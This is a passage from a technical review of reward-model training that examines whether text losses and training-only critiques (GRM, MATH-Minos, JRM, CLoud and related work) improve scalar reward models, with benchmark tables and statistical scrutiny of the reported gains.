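$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \alpha_{\text{DPO}}\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi^*_\theta) + \alpha_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi^*_\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss. Up to this point, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the reward model in another notation, so any change in its probabilities is a change in the scores. GRM then replaces $\pi^*_\theta$ with the language head, which has weights of its own. The language head can make a preferred response more probable while every score stays the same, and only the shared backbone connects the two. From this step on, the derivation motivates the text loss but doesn't justify it, and any robustness that the adversarial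 objective would have provided no longer follows.

Yang and colleagues also tested a variant of the objective without a language head. They dropped $Z_\theta(x)$ and added a term that rewards high scores for preferred responses. With 40,000 training pairs, this variant reached 70.0 percent accuracy on one out-of-distribution test, against 70.3 for an ordinary reward model and 78.7 for GRM. The result suggests that GRM's benefit comes from predicting text and not from the adversarial idea, but the comparison is weak because, without $Z_\theta(x)$, a model can satisfy the added term by raising all its scores equally, which changes no ranking.

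### Accuracy from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs

The main experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences. The out-of-distribution tests were MT-Bench's human judgments of chat responses and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the table, "frozen" means only the reward head was trained, and "ordinary" means preference training without a text loss. GRM uses the supervised loss.

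| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
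| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM gained 6.4 to 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.1 to 2.9 on familiar data, as expected if a text loss preserves the pretrained network. The MT-Bench results fit this pattern less well, because the gain there at 8,000 pairs was smaller than the gain on familiar data.

Comparing ordinary training with a frozen backbone gives a more direct sign of distortion. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training was 3.9 points more accurate than the frozen backbone on familiar data but 3.7 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. The two were level on MT-Bench. With more data, ordinary training beat the frozen backbone on every test, so the pretrained features alone were not enough. GRM's largest gain on HHH-Alignment came at 40,000 pairs, where this sign of distortion had already disappeared. Fine-tuning may still have been losing useful features there while gaining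 more than it lost, but this comparison can't measure the loss separately.

On RewardBench, a larger benchmark of about 3,000 examples, the gains varied with the model and the reward head:

| Base model | Training pairs | Ordinary | GRM, two-layer head | GRM, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
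| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 400,000 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

With the larger model, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as many. GRM also raised the average score from 84.7 to 87.0 in an experiment that updated all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA. But some of the differences have little to do with the text loss. On the reasoning questions, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 64.8 without a text loss, 61.5 with GRM's two-layer head and 77.0 with its linear head.

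Yang and colleagues also varied the text-loss weight, $\alpha$. Out-of-distribution accuracy was higher at values between 0 and 0.1 than at either endpoint. The text loss could be acting as a constraint that helps until it becomes too tight. It could also be teaching the model new things, since too much weight on any second task leaves less for the first.

### Training on unrelated text

The most informative experiment replaced the preferred responses with passages from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text that includes web pages, scientific papers and books. The number of passages matched the size of the preference dataset. The passages were unrelated to the prompts and responses, so they carried no information about which response people preferred. The last column shows how much of GRM's usual gain this version recovered.

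| Training pairs | Test | No text loss | Preferred responses | Unrelated text | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 74% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 | 74.5 | 50% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 97% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 82% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 91% |
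| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 74.3 | 141% |

The best evidence for the preservation view is that, with 400,000 pairs, a text loss on unrelated text did about as well as one on the preferred responses. It scored 0.6 points lower on HHH-Alignment and 0.9 points higher on MT-Bench. Unrelated text can't teach a reward model which of two chat responses is better, so the gain must have come from the general effect of text prediction on the backbone.

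With 40,000 pairs, unrelated text recovered only half the gain on HHH-Alignment, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference data is the better source of text when data is scarce. That conclusion rests mostly on the HHH-Alignment result, since unrelated text was only 0.1 points behind on MT-Bench and 0.7 on familiar data. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so a difference of 4.2 points is about nine pairs, and the published figures have no error ranges.

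*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds to the doubt. It reports 75.1 percent for GRM on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, compared with 78.7 originally. The other baselines match the original figures to the decimal, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues probably copied those and retrained only GRM. They don't specify which text loss they used for it. If it was the supervised loss, two runs of the same method differed by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the gap between using preferred responses and using unrelated text. If GRM's score is taken as 75.1, unrelated text would have recovered 88 percent of the gain.

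If the gap is real, preservation can explain part of it. Chat responses resemble the test data more than book pages do, so predicting them may protect more of the features needed for scoring. They are also the same sequences that the reward head scores, while the book passages are separate. The amount of text may matter too, since going from 40,000 to 400,000 examples raised the unrelated-text version's score on HHH-Alignment by 4.7 points and the default version's by only 1.1. Alternatively, the preferred responses may have taught the model something about preferences.

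The experiment also does not show whether the text loss preserved old features or had some broader effect. Any second loss changes how training updates the weights, and this alone can limit overfitting. GRM's experiments did not include a version with scrambled words, which would help distinguish these explanations because it would supply a second gradient without requiring the features of normal language.

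### The label inside the preferred response

GRM's default text target is a flawed control because it is the preferred response, so it carries information from the preference label. Training the language head to predict these responses may lead the backbone to represent what makes them preferable, and the reward head could use that. The default version therefore can't show by itself that the text loss helps only by preserving the pretrained network.

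The other two text losses provide some evidence that the label is not the main cause. Both contrast the preferred response with the rejected one, so they use the label more directly than the supervised loss does. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 71.6 percent with the DPO loss, 76.6 with the reference-free version and 78.7 with the supervised loss. With 400,000 pairs, all three were between 79.2 and 79.8. If the gain came from repeating the label, the DPO loss should not have come last. But the DPO loss may have been too weak, because at the same $\alpha$ its slope starts at about half that of the supervised loss and shrinks as the two responses separate.

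Training the language head on a response picked at random from each pair would be a cleaner test. The text would have the same style and subject as before, but the choice of response would not depend on the label.

GRM's results show that a text loss can improve a scalar reward model even when the text contains no evaluation, but they don't rule out that critiques would add more. A gain over a model with no text loss is therefore not enough to credit the critiques' content. Studies of critiques need to compare against a model trained on other text instead, as in JRM's controls.

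### A failed retest and a rival

Zhang and colleagues also trained GRM on 40,000 pairs with text-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its score on RewardBench ranged from about 45 to 65 and stayed below that of an ordinary reward model at every weight. They attribute the lower scores to a conflict between predicting the next token and scoring responses, though they did not measure the gradients.

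The failures at three of those weights are unsurprising, since the original study had found poorer results at 0.1. The failure at 0.01 is more serious, because that is GRM's default and the original study reported a gain of 2.3 points or more in a similar setting. The learning rate was half the original, which may have contributed to the failure. The main RewardBench table in the same paper shows GRM ahead of the ordinary model, but Zhang and colleagues took those figures from the GRM study, so they are not a replication.

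*HAF-RM*, which like GRM appeared in 2024, keeps the language head, adds a DPO loss to the preference loss, and claims that this second loss stops the internal representation from degrading. Average accuracy over five familiar datasets rose by 3.4 to 4.8 points for three base models. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on others of the same kind, the average gain was only 0.9 to 2.3 points. On related parts of RewardBench, the average gain was 1.7 points for the smallest model (the paper prints 8.35, which is the sum of the differences, not their average) and 6.8 and 7.8 points for the other two. Those two higher averages come mostly from a few very large differences, including one of 33 points.

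These results support joint training but give little evidence about why it works. A method that mainly protected general features should help more on other datasets than on familiar ones, but the tests on datasets of the same kind show the reverse. The DPO loss also contains the preference label, and *HAF-RM* includes no version with unrelated text.

### Regularization without text

If a text loss only limits overfitting, cheaper methods might do the same. The GRM study compared three. A margin loss asks for a larger score difference when the preference is stronger. Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. An ensemble averages the scores of three reward models. These are their results on HHH-Alignment:

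| Method | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Margin loss | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| Label smoothing | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| GRM | 78.7 | 79.8 |

Only the ensemble helped at both sizes, recovering 23 and 53 percent of GRM's gain. The results on RewardBench were less clear. With the 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 pairs, label smoothing scored 70.6 and the ensemble 71.0, about the same as GRM's 70.8 with its default head. With the 7-billion-parameter model and 40,000 pairs, GRM scored 78.4, well above label smoothing's 72.1 and the ensemble's 69.3.

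A formula from Wang and colleagues helps to explain why label smoothing is a poor substitute. If $d$ is the score difference and $\epsilon$ the assumed rate of wrong labels, the smoothed loss equals

$$-\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

The added term discourages large score differences but does not directly constrain the features that produce them. In the toy case with length and correctness, it would shrink the score difference without changing the share that comes from correctness. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, acts directly on the features. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers that score only complete solutions overfitted without dropout and improved greatly with it. They did not test whether dropout could replace the text loss.

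An auxiliary task can also do well without text. Zhang and colleagues added a second head that predicts human ratings of a response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The version that doesn't use this head for scoring reached 77.4 percent on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs and 83.2 percent with 400,000. They report 75.1 and 79.6 percent for GRM. These results are evidence against any claim that text is essential, but they don't show that regularization is enough, because the ratings supply new information about what makes a response good.

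None of these comparisons includes the closest alternative to a text loss, which is to train the reward head first and the whole network afterward. This addresses feature distortion directly, needs no text and adds little computation. The GRM study included a frozen backbone and full preference training, but not the two in sequence. If that sequence matched GRM, a text loss would be one of several ways to protect a backbone from a randomly initialized head. A worse result would mean that the text loss also helps in some other way.

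## The case that the critique teaches the model what to judge

GRM improved even when its text was unrelated to the responses, so part of the benefit of a text loss doesn't depend on the text's content. On the content view, critiques add a further benefit because they identify what makes a response good or bad and often where it goes wrong.

If this view is right, more accurate critiques should produce better reward models, and similar text without the evaluation should help less. MATH-Minos and JRM provide the most direct evidence. Both improved on models trained without critiques, but a stronger language model wrote the critiques in each case, so the gain may be ordinary distillation.

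### What a label leaves out

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a preference label conveys "at most a single bit" of information. A label often conveys less. If a well-calibrated model already gives one response a 90 percent chance of being preferred, the label conveys 0.47 bits on average.

As in the toy case with length and correctness, labels can fail to show which feature decided the choice. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a robot arm should pick up a large box, but in every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. The sentence "because it picks up the large box" would make clear that the choice depended on size rather than color. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in text, where a model may learn to reward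 detail or politeness even when they are irrelevant.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tried to prove that explanations help. They study rationales, which explain why one response is better than another. Let $Z$ be the preference label, $S$ the prompt with its two responses, and $R$ the rationale. Their theorem bounds the generalization error, the gap between the loss on new data and on the $n$ training examples:

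$$\text{with rationales:}\ \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta\big)} \qquad \text{without:}\ \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies, and $I(\theta;Z)$ is the information that the trained weights $\theta$ contain about the labels. The term $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$ measures how much the weights memorize about particular prompts and responses. With rationales, the small constants $\delta$ and $\eta$ replace this term. $\delta$ bounds that memorization, and $\eta$ bounds $H(R \mid Z)$, the information in a rationale that the label doesn't determine.

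The theorem offers little support for training-only critiques. It concerns a model that predicts the label from both the responses and the rationale, so the model still needs a rationale after training. The condition on $\eta$ also conflicts with the one-bit argument. Since $H(R) \le H(Z) + H(R \mid Z)$, a rationale that satisfies the condition contains at most one bit plus $\eta$. A critique that identifies an arithmetic error in the third line contains far more than that, so the bound becomes weak for the critiques that should be most useful.

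### Reasons that the score has to use

Hwang and colleagues tested their system, ReCouPLe, on simulated robots. ReCouPLe uses the reasons for preferences only during training, and afterward it scores a robot's behavior given a description of the task. It doesn't learn to write the reasons. A frozen language model converts each reason into a vector, and ReCouPLe splits its representation of the behavior into a part along that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The training loss requires the first part to explain the preference and the second to contribute equally to the scores of the two behaviors being compared.

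In the experiments, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Size and color always went together within each training task, and the test swapped the colors. Hwang and colleagues also trained a model with a simpler auxiliary loss, which pushed the preferred behavior to score higher along the reason's vector but didn't restrict the main score. The table gives average accuracy after the swap and uses the stricter of ReCouPLe's two versions.

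| Input and number of training tasks | Preferences only | With auxiliary reason loss | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions, two tasks | 71.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
| Object positions, four tasks | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Camera images, two tasks | 42.0 | 55.2 | 84.7 |
| Camera images, four tasks | 70.5 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

Reasons given during training can therefore improve a scalar reward model that never receives them when it is used. But the auxiliary loss helped only with camera images, and always less than ReCouPLe. The text loss in GRM or JRM is more like that auxiliary loss, since nothing forces the reward head to rely on what the text describes. The experiment is also an easy test of whether reasons help, because the researchers generated them automatically and every one stated that the cube was larger.

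### MATH-Minos

*LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used real critiques as prediction targets. Its system, MATH-Minos, started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already learned to solve math problems. The model first learned to predict 30,000 critiques, each of which marked every step of a solution true or false and explained why. It then learned from 440,000 solutions labeled for correctness. Because each label applied to a single solution, this second stage used a classification loss instead of the preference loss. After training, the model scored a solution in one forward pass, without writing anything.

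GPT-4 Turbo wrote the critiques. Without help, it judged only 85.1 percent of steps correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 59.7 percent on the harder MATH set, so the researchers gave it the correct label for each step and asked it only to explain the label. Graduate students reviewed the results.

For the main test, a language model wrote 256 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct when the verifier worked alone. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

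| First-stage training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.9 |
| Critiques by GPT-4 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| Critiques by Qwen2-72B | 87.5 | 36.8 |
| Critiques by Mistral-7B | 85.4 | 34.5 |
| Worked solutions by GPT-4 | 85.8 | 36.2 |

The differences are small for tests of this size. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points on the 1,319 GSM8K problems and about 2.2 points on the 500 MATH500 problems. The gains from GPT-4's critiques, 1.1 and 1.5 points, amount to about 15 problems and 7 or 8 problems. Two verifiers that choose from the same solutions agree on most problems, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score alone. If their results differed on 5 percent of GSM8K problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, and the gain would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

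The ablation tables in the paper show a larger effect on GSM8K, with 88.2 percent for MATH-Minos and 86.2 for the plain verifier. However, the main results list 88.2 as the accuracy of MATH-Minos with majority voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. The plain verifier scored 86.6 with majority voting. The gain is therefore 1.6 points if both use voting and 1.1 if neither does, rather than 2.0.

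Gao, Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate test, where the verifiers classified 20,000 individual GSM8K solutions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy rose from about 86 to 88 percent with GPT-4's critiques. If the solutions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.2 points. It is larger because many solutions answer the same problem, but chance is still a less likely explanation here than in the best-of-256 test.

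### What improved the verifier

MATH-Minos trained on critiques first and then on 440,000 labels, with no text loss to protect the backbone in the second stage. The preservation view therefore doesn't easily explain its gain. The critiques might still have helped by familiarizing the model with mathematical text, and the comparison with worked solutions helps test this. Those solutions used the same number of GPT-4 tokens and made almost no difference. But as Gao, Cai and colleagues note, the model had already trained on many good solutions, so it could learn little from more of them. Pairing each critique with a solution it wasn't written for would have been a better control, since the critiques would have been just as new to the model.

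The quality of the critiques also seems to matter. When GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the step labels, accuracy in classifying solutions rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 when GPT-4 had the labels. With critiques by the small Mistral model, the verifier scored below the baseline on both best-of-256 tests, though by less than one standard error on each.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the step labels. Each critique labels every step true or false, while the plain verifier had only one label for the whole solution. A process reward model, which scores each step and trains on step labels, reached 87.1 percent on GSM8K and 36.7 on MATH500 without any critiques, which is most of the gain on GSM8K and about half of it on MATH500. Adding critiques to the process reward model raised the figures to 87.6 and 37.8. The explanations may have contributed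 something, but these remaining gains are well within the margin of error. A first stage that predicted only the true-or-false labels would have separated the two effects directly.

Gao, Cai and colleagues collected 600 training solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. These solutions are labeled correct, so training on them pushes the verifier to overlook the fault. The plain verifier still recognized 74 percent of them as flawed, and MATH-Minos recognized 92 percent. The researchers think MATH-Minos learned from the many critiques that contradicted the positive labels. But the test used training examples, and the step labels alone could have taught MATH-Minos to recognize the flaws.

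### JRM

JRM tests the content view with preference pairs and joint training. Yang, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 write the 200,000 critiques to justify assigned scores. They also told it to give the coordinates of a box around every edited region and to mark each comment with the region it concerned, so the critiques locate errors as well as name them. Separate critiques covered visual quality, including problems such as inconsistent shadows or distorted faces.

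The reward head produces two scores, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality. The preference loss treats each score as a bell curve with its own mean and width, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both curves to allow for inconsistent annotations.

The next table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of image-editing preferences. EditReward is an earlier scalar reward model trained on preferences from the same source.

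| Model | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted as a judge | 56.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted as a judge | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| EditReward | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| JRM without the text loss | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| JRM | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they share a backbone, a set of preferences and a training procedure. Adding critiques raised accuracy by 5.9 and 4.1 points.

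EditReward uses an older backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so Yang, Long and colleagues also trained a version of JRM on that backbone. This version reached 83.7 and 68.4 percent, 4.5 and 2.7 points above EditReward. The newer backbone therefore isn't the reason for JRM's lead, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. The EditReward figures come from that model's own paper, and there is no version of JRM on the older backbone without the text loss, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

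The researchers also varied the text-loss weight:

| $\alpha$ | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.3 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.9 | 84.7 | 70.9 |

All four models with critiques beat the one without them by at least 3 points on both benchmarks. A single lucky training run can't explain that gain, but an unlucky run at $\alpha = 0$ could. The published figures average five runs of each evaluation, which doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs of the reward model.

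### Why a weight of 0.9 does no harm

Accuracy on MMRB2 is the highest in the table at $\alpha = 0.9$, where the preference loss has only a tenth of the total weight. GRM, by contrast, did best with auxiliary-loss weights between 0 and 0.1.

The optimizer is part of the explanation. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 scales the reward head's gradients by 0.1, but AdamW's rescaling cancels this factor, so the head learns about as fast as before. The new balance between the losses affects only the backbone, where the relative weight of the text loss, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, rises from 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$ to 9 at $\alpha = 0.9$, a factor of 21.

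The backbone can tolerate this if predicting critiques and predicting preferences require similar features. In the earlier example with one weight, the two losses had different minima, so a large $\alpha$ pulled the weight away from the best point for the main loss. If both losses had the same minimum, no value of $\alpha$ would pull it away. JRM's critiques come close to that case because each one justifies a score for the image, so a backbone that can predict the justification already represents much of what the reward head needs. Ordinary chat responses or book passages have no such connection to the score, so giving their loss most of the weight should leave the backbone less suited to scoring.

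This account favors the content view, but the comparison with GRM can't confirm it because the same $\alpha$ has different effects in the two systems. A sweep over $\alpha$ with neutral captions in place of critiques would be more convincing. If the content matters, accuracy should fall at high $\alpha$ with captions but not with critiques.

### Whether critiques keep the model able to read images

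JRM's gain might also come from preserving abilities the backbone already has. To judge an edit, the backbone has to recognize, count and locate objects. Preference training may weaken these abilities, and predicting text about images may maintain them.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, report a large decline of this kind in HPSv3, the scalar reward model for generated images whose preference loss JRM adopted. HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was 10.2 points more accurate than that model on human preferences, but 12.9 points less accurate on tests of composition, position and counting (76.5 percent against 89.4). In their own experiments with a smaller model, neither LoRA nor training only the last few layers prevented much of the decline.

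The size of this decline is uncertain because of the tests used to measure it. Each test shows one image with two prompts, and the correct prompt should receive the higher score. But preference pairs compare two images for the same prompt, and the preference loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same offset to every image's score for a given prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so preference training never makes scores comparable across prompts. A model could keep all its visual abilities and still fail these tests because its scores for different prompts have different offsets.

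Offsets are probably not the full explanation. Su and colleagues added training pairs with the same image and different prompts, then used the new reward model to select among images generated for the same prompt. On prompts that require exact objects and arrangements, the selected images scored 4.0 percent better on average than those selected by other reward models. An offset can't affect which of a prompt's images is selected, so ordinary preference training seems to leave visual understanding weaker than it could be.

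Critiques of edited images could fix this weakness by preserving visual features or by teaching the model which of them matter. JRM compares critiques with neutral captions, which also require the model to look at the images. The critiques did better, which is some evidence that they teach the model which features matter.

### Whether it is only distillation

Training a small model on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, usually improves the small model. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) used the same arrangement as JRM for ordinary classification. A large language model wrote rationales, and a small model learned to predict both the label and the rationale but produced only the label when used. If JRM and MATH-Minos are also cases of distillation, critiques may be just one way to transfer a stronger model's knowledge.

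This objection is compatible with the content view, since knowledge transferred through critiques is still content. But it raises the practical questions of whether critiques work without a stronger model to write them, and whether the stronger model's scores would work as well as its critiques.

JRM's results rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the reward model just copies its teacher's verdicts. GPT-5 agreed with human preferences on 75.5 percent of EditReward-Bench pairs, less often than JRM did without any critiques. But GPT-5 already had the score when it wrote the critiques, so it didn't have to reach a verdict. It may be mediocre at judging which edit people prefer and still be much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at noticing a misplaced shadow, a skill JRM could have learned from it.

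MATH-Minos provides some evidence that the teacher's strength matters. Critiques from Qwen2-72B worked about as well as GPT-4's, while those from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model didn't help, even though Mistral also had the step labels. Gao, Cai and colleagues suspect that a model of this size can't explain mathematical errors accurately.

Just and colleagues found the opposite. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models with DPO and added a text loss on rationales. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B learned from its own rationales on up to 12,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4o compared its responses with those of other models. On one dataset, DPO alone needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO with rationales needed about 3,000. Rationales from two other small models worked nearly as well. No stronger model helped write the rationales,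 so distillation from one can't explain the gain.

This finding may not carry over to scalar reward models. A DPO-trained model writes its responses with the same language head that learns the rationales, so the rationales can affect its style directly. On that dataset, responses had an average length of 364 after training with rationales, compared with 2,021 after DPO alone. Just and colleagues observed that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The model may have won by writing more concisely, without becoming better at telling good responses from bad ones. When the researchers assigned the rationales to the wrong examples, the model trained on them won less than 1 percent of comparisons with the one trained on correct rationales. Such a lopsided result suggests that the mismatched rationales damaged the model's writing. A scalar reward model writes nothing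 in use, so its text loss can affect its scores only through the backbone.

Their experiments also complicate the claim that critiques work by locating specific errors. Models learned faster from general rationales, which praised qualities such as clarity or directness, than from detailed ones about the particular prompt and response. Training with either kind beat DPO alone. General reasons recur across many examples, which may make them easier to learn from.

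### Scores or scrambled words instead of critiques

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-Reward* that a reward model needs to reproduce a teacher's judgments but not its reasoning. Their teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model for rating generated images, reasons in writing and then assigns a probability to each possible score. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to reproduce those probabilities without writing anything. The student agreed with human preferences 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for the teacher. It also beat a student that wrote its own reasoning and learned from the teacher's feedback on it.

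This result is compatible with the one-bit argument, because a distribution of scores contains more information than a preference label. It shows that the extra information doesn't have to be text. Neither JRM nor MATH-Minos includes a version trained on the teacher's scores instead of its critiques, so it's impossible to tell how much the prose contributes.

Another finding casts doubt on the importance of coherent prose. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained three small language models on labels and rationales, then repeated the training with the words of each rationale in random order. Scrambling the words lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points when the rationale came before the label, but by only about 1 point when it came after. Putting the label first is closer to how training-only critiques work, because the model has to produce its answer before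 it reaches the text.

A scrambled rationale still contains the right words for its example. If "wrong", "function" and "mitochondria" appear in any order after an incorrect answer, the backbone must still represent that the answer is about mitochondria, and possibly that it is wrong, to predict them. The result is consistent with a weak form of the content view, in which critiques teach the model what to look for. It fits less well with the idea that the model absorbs the critique's line of reasoning, as the JRM paper describes it when comparing the model to a human expert. Scrambling JRM's critiques within each example would test that idea directly.

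### Experiments that are still missing

No published study appears to have trained a scalar reward model for general text on preference pairs with training-only critiques. MATH-Minos (2024) comes closest, but it covers only mathematics and uses correctness labels. JRM uses preference pairs but covers only image editing. Recent systems for text that combine critiques with a scalar score, such as Lee and colleagues' LatentRM, let the scorer read the critique, so their results don't show what the critique would contribute as a training target alone.

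Human-written critiques are also untested in this role. Using them would remove the stronger model from the experiment. They might be more faithful, because a person who compares two responses can report the actual reason for their choice, while GPT-5 had to find a plausible reason for a score it hadn't assigned.

The necessary data already exist. HelpSteer3, an open collection of human preferences, also contains critiques written by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained scalar reward models on the preferences with a modified Bradley-Terry loss. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 of the critiques, but to train a generative reward model. A language model first extracted key points from the critiques. The researchers used these to train a separate model to list what a good critique of any two responses should cover, even when no human critique exists. They then rewarded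 the generative reward model for covering those points correctly when its verdict was also right. This method beat earlier ones on seven benchmarks. The separate model is not needed after training, but the generative reward model still writes a critique every time it judges.

Li and colleagues describe human critiques as scarce and costly, which may be why nobody has tried them as training-only targets. Still, 12,000 is not far below the 30,000 that MATH-Minos used. A researcher could train one scalar reward model on these preferences alone, a second with the human critiques as an added target, and a third with a strong model's scores for the same responses instead. Comparing the first two would show whether critiques help without a stronger model, and the third would show whether scores could replace them.

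## The case for writing the critique before scoring

Supporters of CLoud and similar systems think a critique helps mainly by giving the model reasoning it can use when it scores. A single forward pass can perform only as many sequential steps as the network has layers, but a model that writes a critique first can record intermediate results and use them in later passes. A model that writes nothing when it scores can't do this, whatever it learned from critiques in training.

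If this view is right, critiques should help most on problems that take several steps, such as mathematics. A model that learned to write critiques should also lose most of its advantage when it scores without writing one first.

### Critiques from an outside model

Ye and colleagues add an outside model's critique to the reward model's input and train without a text loss. Their reward model never learns to write, so any gain has to come from reading the critiques. The same outside model wrote the critiques for the training and test responses. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on 5,000 preference pairs. RewardBench's Chat Hard category consists of trick questions where the worse answer looks appealing.

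| Backbone | Critiques | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command 35B (base model) | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| Command 35B (base model) | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

Command R is the same base model after further fine-tuning, including on a large amount of preference data. Critiques helped the base model in every category but helped Command R only on Chat Hard. On PandaLM, a separate test, they lowered Command R's accuracy from 63.4 to 51.3 percent. Much of what the base model gained from critiques was apparently knowledge it could also have acquired from preference data. The scaling experiments support this, since the advantage of training with Command R+ critiques over plain preference training had almost vanished at 200,000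 pairs.

The estimate that one good critique is worth 40 preference pairs comes from the same experiments, in which 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 pairs without critiques. But 5,000 pairs were too few to train a working reward model. Accuracy on Chat was below the 50 percent expected from guessing and rose to about 91 percent with 10,000 pairs. Starting the comparison from such a weak model favors critiques.

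The outside model's own judgment is another possible source of the gain. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each response directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7 percent of the reasoning pairs correctly, while the reward model that started from the base model and took Command R+'s critiques as input reached 81.4 percent. They concluded that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. But 6.7 percent is far below chance, probably because Command R+ often gave both responses the same score and the test counted ties as errors, so the result is weak evidence about Command R+'s knowledge.

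### Models that write their own critiques

CLoud scores responses without an outside model. Ankner and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model to predict critiques written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The trained model then wrote its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replaced the originals. Finally, the researchers added a reward head that takes the hidden state after the critique as input, and trained the whole model on the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the text loss. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which correspond to a text-loss weight $\alpha$ between 0.43 and 0.56.

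CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was higher than a plain scalar reward model's, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. In best-of-16 selection, CLoud raised the win rate against a fixed opponent by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion.

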